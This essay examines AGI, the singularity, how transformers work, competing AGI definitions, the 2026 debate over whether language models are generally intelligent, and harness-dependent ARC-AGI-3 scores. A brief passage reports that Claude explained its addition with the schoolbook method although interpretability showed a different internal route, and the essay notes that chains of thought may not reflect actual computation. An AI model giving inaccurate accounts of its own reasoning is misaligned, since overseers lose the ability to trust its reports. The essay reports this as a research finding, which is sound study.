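# AGI, the singularity, and whether AI systems think as people do

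## The three claims and how a transformer works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability. People disagree about what exactly qualifies and whether any existing system does. The singularity is a hypothetical period of change too fast for people to predict or steer. It would follow an intelligence explosion, in which growth in AI capability keeps accelerating because of recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

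Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now provoke most of the argument, but both ideas are decades older. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further on tasks and human preferences.

Arguments about these systems tend to run three claims together:

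1. Resemblance: current AI systems work in ways that resemble human thought.
2. Generality: AI systems have the breadth of human intellectual ability, or soon will.
3. Acceleration: AI systems will improve AI at an accelerating rate.

Even if chatbots merely recombine text, it doesn't follow that all three claims are false. Nor does it follow that AI progress will accelerate because a chatbot seems to think like a person in a good conversation, though people may easily make either inference.

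### Where the terms come from

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Turing knew that the game measures only a machine's performance, not how the machine produces it.

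Another British mathematician gave the acceleration claim its classic form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

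Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into this debate. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of it in print to a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine. Vinge (1993) gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He credited the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier remark about "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but thought von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might never happen. If engineers failed to automate the growing complexity of design work and hardware progress levelled off, the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway growth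 in intelligence. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much wider readership.

In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin and wanted a title less provocative than "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel eventually accepted it for want of anything better. Kurzweil was using "strong AI" at the time, but philosophers already used that term for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Definitions have multiplied since, and *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that measures AI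 capabilities, lists Gubrud's alongside the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

### Why no claim settles the others

Resemblance to human thought does not entail generality. In the 1980s researchers built Soar, a program that stores symbols in a long-term and a short-term memory and manipulates them, as one school of psychology holds that people do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, count symbolic architectures of this kind among the most influential models of human cognition of the past half century. If that school is right about some part of human reasoning, Soar resembles human thought in that part, but it still cannot do most of what an ordinary adult can do.

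General intelligence does not entail accelerating progress either. Imagine a laboratory staffed by AI systems, each as good as a human researcher. Every advance they make speeds up their work by 10 per cent, but the next advance always takes twice as much work as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes about 1.8 years and the third about 3.3. These systems have general intelligence and improve themselves, yet their progress slows down. Whether real AI research behaves like this is an empirical matter, but the example needs only to be coherent. Human beings, who have general intelligence and have not redesigned their own brains, are a weaker counterexample because machines have advantages they lack. A machine can be copied without a twenty-year education, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster than those of neurons. Gubrud had already made the main points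 of this reply in 1997.

Acceleration does not entail generality either. A system that was superb at AI research and useless at everything else could still drive acceleration, at least for a while.

Generality and acceleration could also hold while resemblance is false. Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well. Gubrud's definition of AGI also leaves resemblance open, since such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, so long as they can replace human brains in the work at hand. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through vastly more positions than any person could consider. A machine that handled every intellectual task,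 including AI research, by a comparably alien method would satisfy generality and might well bring about acceleration, but nobody would say that it thought as people do.

Good, by contrast, wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. This is a prediction about what engineers will need, and they could disprove it by building such a machine without that understanding.

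The claims are still relevant to one another. People are the only uncontested example of general intelligence, so if a machine used their methods, that would be some reason to expect its abilities to be as broad as theirs. If it used other methods, we would lose that reason, but it would not follow that the machine's abilities had reached a limit.

### From text to the next token

Judging the resemblance claim requires knowing what current systems do when they run. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The recurrent networks then in use worked through a text one word at a time and carried the context forward in a state of fixed size. Keller and Eisenmann point out that, with a long novel, such a network has to compress or overwrite material from the early chapters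 to make room for the later ones. A transformer processes all the positions in a text together, which allows parallel training, and it links any two positions in a constant number of steps, however far apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues justified the design on these engineering grounds, without appealing to the brain, so they were not aiming for any resemblance it may have to human thought.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then swaps each number for a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training (512 of them in the base version of the 2017 model). One can think of the vector as a first guess at the token's meaning. The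 2017 design adds a second vector to each one to encode the token's position, because the network handles all positions at once and would otherwise have no information about word order.

Next comes attention, the step that moves information between positions. Consider the word "bat" in "baseball bat". Its initial vector might carry features of both the animal and the sporting equipment, and the network has to use the earlier word to sort this out. From the vector at each position, learned matrices compute three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, compared with the key at another, determines how much of the other position's value flows in. In symbols,

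$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key.

For example, if d is 4, the query for "bat" might be (1, 1, 1, 1), the key for "baseball" (1, 1, 1, 1), and the key for "bat" itself (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the query's entries by the matching entries in each key and adding up the products gives raw scores of 4 for "baseball" and 0 for "bat". Dividing by √4 gives scaled scores of 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one by raising the constant e to each score and dividing each result by the total. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, for "baseball" and 1/8.39, or about 0.12, for "bat".

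Suppose the first number in each value vector stands for "sport" and the second for "animal", though the numbers in real vectors seldom have such clear meanings. If "baseball" has the value (10, 0) and "bat" the value (5, 5), the mixture is 0.88 × (10, 0) + 0.12 × (5, 5), which is about (9.4, 0.6). The network adds a transformed version of this result to the vector already at "bat", and the sporting sense dominates.

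Training depends on the division by √d. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d at 64, the value in the 2017 model, a typical raw score is about 8 in size. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights of roughly 0.9997 and 0.0003, and a small change in either score then barely moves the weights. Training relies on the effects of such small changes, and here the effect is some 300 times weaker than in the "baseball bat" case. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why the division helps. More recent expositions, such as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), state it without that caution.

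A transformer runs several of these operations, called "heads", side by side. Each has its own learned matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. When the model generates text, a mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no information reaches earlier positions from words the model has yet to predict.

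After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. In the 2017 model, it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces every negative one with zero, and reduces the result to 512. Attention and feed-forward steps make up a layer, and the model stacks these layers, six in each half of the original translation system. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

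### How training sets the weights

The numbers in those matrices, called weights, start out random and are set by training, not written by a programmer. The training procedure shows the network enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3, while a probability of 0.5 incurs 0.69. The procedure then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Earlier systems typically needed data that people had labelled for one particular task, but here the next token in the text serves as the label. To the surprise of many researchers, models trained this way could handle a vast range of tasks they had not been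 specifically trained for.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In one version, the scores are based on human raters' judgements. Another kind of training produces "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

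This text could help because one pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so a fixed amount of computation goes into each token. A model that has written down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 can use both results to work out 17 × 24 with a single addition. The intermediate text serves as working memory, but that doesn't show that it accurately records the computation inside the network.

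In ordinary use, all the weights stay fixed. A model can still use a fact from earlier in a conversation because attention draws on every token that remains in its input. Some chatbots seem to remember their users from one week to the next, typically because the software around the model has saved notes and put them back into the input.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Critics who deny that language models think as people do often base their case on this training procedure. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who says language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and so lack any capacity for meaning. "It predicts the next word" accurately describes the first stage of training, but it is incomplete as a description of a finished chatbot, because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers that raters prefer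 or that solve a problem. Even without that later stage, the phrase would describe only what the training rewarded, not which computation the training produced.

For example, a sentence might ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One network might have stored this sentence, or something close to it, along with the answer "Austin". Another might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Both give the same token the same high probability, so the training penalty is the same for both. Their predictions would differ on sentences that neither had encountered before, and inspecting their internal computations would also show the difference.

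Keller and Eisenmann support the point by comparing training to evolution, which selects for little more than survival and reproduction yet has produced animals that defend territory and form lasting social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery. A defender of resemblance can use it to show that the critic's inference fails, but it gives no reason to think that any particular language model has developed such machinery.

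There is some direct evidence, though. Keller and Eisenmann report that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, as it answered the Dallas question, and found the two-step route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method works only for some kinds of prompt, because people still cannot interpret much of the activity in these networks. The result is evidence that next-token training can produce more than stored word sequences, but it does not show that the model reasons this way in general.

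Engineers have to investigate a machine they built as if it were a natural object. Turing allowed for this in 1950, when he wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because they used a largely experimental method to build it.

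## Whether current systems already have general intelligence

People who accept the same test results still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, largely because they mean different things by the term. The question should be easier to settle than whether AI systems think as people do, because it concerns only what the systems can do, and engineers can test that even if they can't explain how a language model works.

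### What would count as AGI

Shane Legg, who suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", later tried to capture intelligence itself in a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

An agent here is any rule for choosing actions. An environment, μ, is any program that takes those actions and returns observations and rewards, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V is the agent's expected total reward in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

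Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that was perfect in the simpler one and useless in the other would score 0.125. An agent that collected half the reward in the simpler one and all of it in the other would score about 0.094, so it would rank lower even though it can cope with both. The full sum covers infinitely many environments, but strength in one can still make up for failure in another. The measure also sets no threshold for general intelligence, and nobody can calculate it, because no program can find K, the length of the shortest program, for every environment.

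OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is much closer to something people could check. A system that only matched people would fail, and so would one that needed a person to set up and check each task. The charter makes no exception for physical work, so a strict reader would include nursing and plumbing. The standard also changes with the economy. If machines make translation almost free, people will spend their money on other things, and machines will have to outperform people at those.

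*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, grades AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging", the grade below Competent, is for systems that do about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The grades exclude physical tasks but include the ability to learn new skills. The paper classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, so under this scheme the only open question is how far up the scale current systems are.

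*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by how people's test scores vary together. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10 per cent, and only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, which was two months old when the scores were published in October 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage.

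This scheme is open to several objections. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that it omits six of the sixteen broad abilities in one standard version of the theory, including smell, touch and physical coordination. The averaging is also disputable, because a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90 per cent, which sounds close to success. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and varies an exponent that controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When the exponent is set to give the geometric mean, the same system scores zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Hendrycks and colleagues never say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

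The best language models of late 2025 did very well at some tasks and failed at others that people find easy, a pattern called jagged capability. Definitions of AGI differ widely on how to classify such a system.

| Definition | What it asks for | Verdict on the best models of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | None, since there is no pass mark and nobody can compute the score |
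| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and better-than-human results at most valuable work | Fail, since people still had to assign and check most of the work |
| *Levels of AGI* | A percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Pass at the Emerging level; anything higher depends on the choice of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten domains | Fail, with 57 per cent for GPT-5 |

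### The argument that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, answered yes. The team consisted of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. In outline, their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, with enough breadth across fields and enough depth within them.
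2. The right comparison is with an individual person, so general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability.
3. People attribute general intelligence to one another because it best explains what others say and do. They don't look inside anyone's head first.
4. The same behaviour should support the same conclusion about a machine.
5. The best language models behave in this way.
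6. None of the usual objections is a good reason to withhold the conclusion.

The second premise is right about expertise. No physicist has also mastered law, Portuguese and organic chemistry, so it would be unfair to fail a machine for gaps of that kind. But nearly any healthy adult can remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, so comparing machines with individuals doesn't excuse a gap there. In reply, David Duffy, a reader of the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which discussed the comment in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, likens the models' deficits to neurological ones, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome. He doesn't think that people with such deficits lack general intelligence. That seems correct, and it is a problem for anyone who requires top performance in every domain. It is less help to someone who uses OpenAI's definition, since severe amnesia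 rules out most jobs.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fifth premise into three levels. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, the first level is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. The team holds that models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude almost every human being.

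At the first level, the best evidence comes from a Turing test at the team's own university. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then decide which was which. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's 70 per cent. However, the experimenters had told the model to adopt a humanlike persona, and without that instruction interrogators chose it only 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so gullibility alone doesn't explain GPT-4.5's success. Still, five minutes of chat tests a rather narrow skill, so the case for general intelligence depends mostly on the second level of evidence.

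### How the comment handles objections

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", which recombine their training text without understanding it. Chen and colleagues reply that a system like that should fail on new problems, and that the models increasingly solve them. Other critics say that the models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. These replies are reasonable up to a point, but they rely on the models' performance, which the critics distrust as evidence.

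The reply to the objection about bodies is weaker. The team argues that requiring a body would be anthropocentric, because people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. But the philosopher Daniel Story, in a comment at Daily Nous, observes that the team's first premise defines general intelligence by the tasks that human beings can do. If some of those tasks involve movement, the definition was already anthropocentric. The team could restrict the definition to tasks that need no body, as DeepMind does, but it would then have to admit that the restriction was a choice.

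On agency, the team grants that current models do not set their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another reader at Daily Nous, replies that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle example shows that something can be intelligent without initiative, but leaves open the disputed question of whether it would be *generally* intelligent.

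The team makes a similar argument about learning. Language models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if general intelligence is partly the ability to learn new skills, the slower learner has less of it. The verdict on current systems depends heavily on whether a definition includes learning or only its results.

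The most convincing reply is to the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently assert falsehoods. People have false memories and cognitive biases too, so occasional errors cannot rule out general intelligence. But this reply doesn't settle whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A philosophy professor can usually say which questions are outside their expertise, as one commenter at Daily Nous points out, while a model's errors are much harder to anticipate.

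### Does the argument assume what it has to prove?

The philosopher Edward Feser objected that the argument begs the question. The objection is strongest against the fourth premise, which assumes that intelligent-looking behaviour counts equally in people and machines. That assumption cannot settle a dispute over whether such behaviour is enough for intelligence.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues at Daily Nous that behaviour alone does not guarantee intelligence. He imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

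Maudlin is right about this, but an inference to the best explanation isn't meant to guarantee its conclusion. It identifies the most plausible cause of the behaviour, and a lookup table is extremely implausible. A table for conversations of just 1,000 characters, using 30 symbols, would need about 10^1477 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant to the conceptual point, and adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that large. His second point assumes that the models are unintelligent, so he begs the question in the opposite direction.

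His better argument is that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how the thing came to exist. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but has reason to look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing fakes. Similarly, knowing that engineers trained a system to imitate human text is a good reason to examine its good answers more closely than a person's, though it does not show that the system only imitates intelligence.

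In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) uses this asymmetry to argue against the comment. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, so attributing intelligence to people is the best explanation available. But engineers built language models and know the principle on which they work, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. To establish AGI, one would have to show that a system behaves in ways that its known mechanism cannot explain.

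The letter is right that people and models are not equally mysterious. Vannacci's longer statement in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, adds that complexity does not make a system a black box when we know its architecture and what its training rewarded. But knowing the architecture and training does not explain why a model solves one new problem and fails at another. Networks with the same training objective can work quite differently inside, as the Dallas example in the previous section showed. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) likewise argues that calling the models "just next-token predictors" needs further justification.

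Vannacci's test is also impossible to pass, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. This would be true even if the computer outperformed every human at everything. A complete mechanistic explanation also does not rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained every word a person said by the firing of neurons, this would not show that the person was unintelligent, because an explanation in terms of reasoning could also be true.

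### Benchmarks and real-world competence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus raised a more empirical objection. They sent *Nature* a short letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The longer version's main claims are that benchmarks are poor evidence of general ability, that similar behaviour can come from different processes, and that the comment has watered down the original meaning of AGI.

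Their argument about benchmarks is strong. A benchmark isolates a skill under controlled conditions, and developers have strong financial reasons to train on material that resembles it, so a model can do well on the test and badly on real work that differs only modestly from it. The comment's second level of evidence consists largely of exams designed for people. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do many other things a doctor needs to do, because the same learning tends to produce both, but we can't assume that this holds for a machine.

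The claim about processes supports their case less. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, and a study in which models matched people's judgments of news sources but used different criteria. These findings are relevant to whether machines think as people do, but they matter to the question of generality only if the different process fails in some cases.

Another difficulty for the historical claim is that the early definitions do not support the complaint that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition for the original standard, but that formula scores an agent only by its reward in its environments. It has no term for understanding or for the process that selects the actions. Gubrud's 1997 definition also leaves the internal workings open. The early definitions required more than good exam results,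 but only because they required behaviour across a very wide range of situations.

In early 2026, the three critics wrote that language models struggled with long-horizon reasoning, lacked persistent goals, relied heavily on human help and remained brittle when conditions changed. They also played down the models' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure.

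### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Results from later in the year bear directly on several of these claims. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test made up of small, unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test and the report, had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions on each level as a human baseline. The scores reflect both whether a player finishes and how efficiently it learns.

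On the same day in September 2026, the foundation published scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can carry over from one request to the next. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher score, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With this adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard harness.

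According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the higher score to declare the AGI era. News reports compared that score with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the earlier model was tested with the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent, which is still about an eightfold increase.

The standard harness score is better for comparing models with one another because every model gets the same conditions. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter score to compare models with people, since the human players kept their memories from one move to the next. Making them rely entirely on written notes would have been a strange way to measure their intelligence. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

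Other models show the same effect as Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described similar gains for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW reports that a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. A reader at Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog that discussed the *Nature* comment in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, had already asked what the "it" is when people ask whether a language model is intelligent. By September, the score depended on whether "it" meant the network or the network together with its software, though the question had sounded like a metaphysical quibble in February.

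Both results are evidence against the idea that models can only reproduce familiar patterns. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, in games that demand exploration. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. If OpenAI's claims are true, the critics' remarks about mathematics no longer hold either. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks of points and lines. It also says that the model has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a game that takes a person many hours, so the unqualified claim that models struggle with long tasks now seems out of date.

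Other parts of the critique have held up better. Astra played the games without instructions, but ARC Prize still set it the task, so the result provides little evidence about persistent goals. The gap between harnesses supports the complaint that models depend on scaffolding, although the scaffolding here was software rather than a human supervisor. Reliability also remains a problem. In independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, cited by TNW, Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 51 per cent of the knowledge questions it failed to answer correctly. This hallucination rate was 92 per cent for its predecessor.

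### What the definitions make of Astra

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets this standard in the games if efficiency is measured by the number of actions, but probably not if it is measured by cost. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough to buy about 1,470 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per attempted game that the foundation paid its participants before bonuses. The definition also covers every skill a human can acquire, while the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize therefore declined to call Astra AGI, and one of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

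Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra would get credit for on-the-spot reasoning and perhaps for some working memory and visual processing. The games do not test hearing or long-term memory storage. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the games are a few terms in an infinite sum. Chen and colleagues could fairly add the result to their evidence, since it counters the suspicion that the models only do well on problems that resemble their training data.

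OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which makes it the most awkward definition for the company. Nobody is paid to solve these games, so even a perfect score is almost no evidence that a model can do such work. Artificial Analysis runs a test that weights tasks by their economic importance, and TNW reports that Astra scored around 80 Elo points below its predecessor on it. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 61 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The test is an imperfect proxy for the charter's standard, and Astra improved by a similar amount on long-horizon knowledge work. Even so, OpenAI should not announce AGI on the basis of a game when its own definition is about work.

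### Is AGI worth aiming at?

The question may be poorly framed. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, since researchers who say they are working towards AGI may want different things. They also argue that a vague goal encourages bad science, because nobody can say which result would count as failure. Choosing which abilities matter is partly a question of values, they add, and the word "general" makes this easy to miss. They recommend that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals, and involve more people in choosing them.

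The disputes over GPT-5 and Astra support much of this criticism. Supporters of AGI as a goal can reply that many useful scientific concepts are vague. Medical researchers have no agreed definition of health, yet they have made a lot of progress by measuring blood pressure and lung function. Current systems also have real and surprising breadth. One network trained mostly to predict text can translate, write programs and solve equations, which a field that studied each task separately could easily have overlooked. Breadth also matters for safety, since a system that can plan, write code and persuade people may be dangerous in ways that testing each ability separately would not reveal.

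This seems to me a good reason to study general ability, but a much weaker reason to argue about when AGI arrives. A hospital considering putting a system in charge of patients' records needs to know whether it will still remember an allergy next week. Hendrycks and colleagues' score of zero for long-term memory storage helps answer that question, but a ruling on whether GPT-5 was an AGI would not.

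## What it would mean for a machine to think as people do

Anyone who claims that a machine thinks as people do has to specify what matches. The neuroscientist David Marr provided the usual way of doing this. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguished four levels at which one can describe the nervous system, and his book *Vision* (1982) reduced them to three. The computational level describes what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementational level describes the physical mechanism that carries out those steps.

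### One sum at three levels

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The teaching notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarise its task as addition, its method as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the total exceeds nine, and its mechanism as wires and transistors. A pocket calculator is much the same, though it may carry in binary.

A calculator, a person and a language model will normally all answer 95 when given the sum 36 + 59. They perform alike on this task, at least for sums of this size, but their methods differ, and the person's is hard to identify. Even for 5 + 7, *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* lists several possibilities: someone might remember the answer, add 5 + 5 to get 10 and then add 2, or count up seven from five.

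Psychologists disagree about how an adult adds 3 and 2. According to *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Groen and Parkman found that first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer to add two numbers for each extra unit in the smaller one, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. For adults the figure was only 20 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults recall the answer. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the rival theory that adults still count, but quickly and automatically.

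Researchers can look inside the language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other determines its last digit. A number near 92 that ends in 5 has to be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating.

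In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a stranger method in three smaller models. These models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its positions on several dials, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. On the ten-mark dial, the marks are 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. For 6 + 9, the angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. For 36 + 59, the angles on the hundred-mark dial are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same position on every dial.

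A network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, so it needs a way to combine them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned to do this for addition on a dial, using the schoolbook formulas for adding angles, such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a larger model, GPT-J, uses the dials. They ran it on one sum and replaced its internal activity for the first number with the pattern their formula gives for a different number. This pushed the output towards the new answer 86 per cent as much as transplanting the real activity for that different number did. The explanation is still incomplete. GPT-J got about a fifth of the sums wrong, and other researchers attribute such models' arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons.

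A claim that a machine thinks as people do needs to specify a range of tasks as well as a level of comparison, such as hardware or method. A calculator and a language model such as Claude are alike at the physical level, since both run on transistors. When adding numbers, the calculator uses a method closer to that of a child with pencil and paper than Claude does. Yet nobody would say that the calculator thinks more like a person than Claude does, because all it can do is add.

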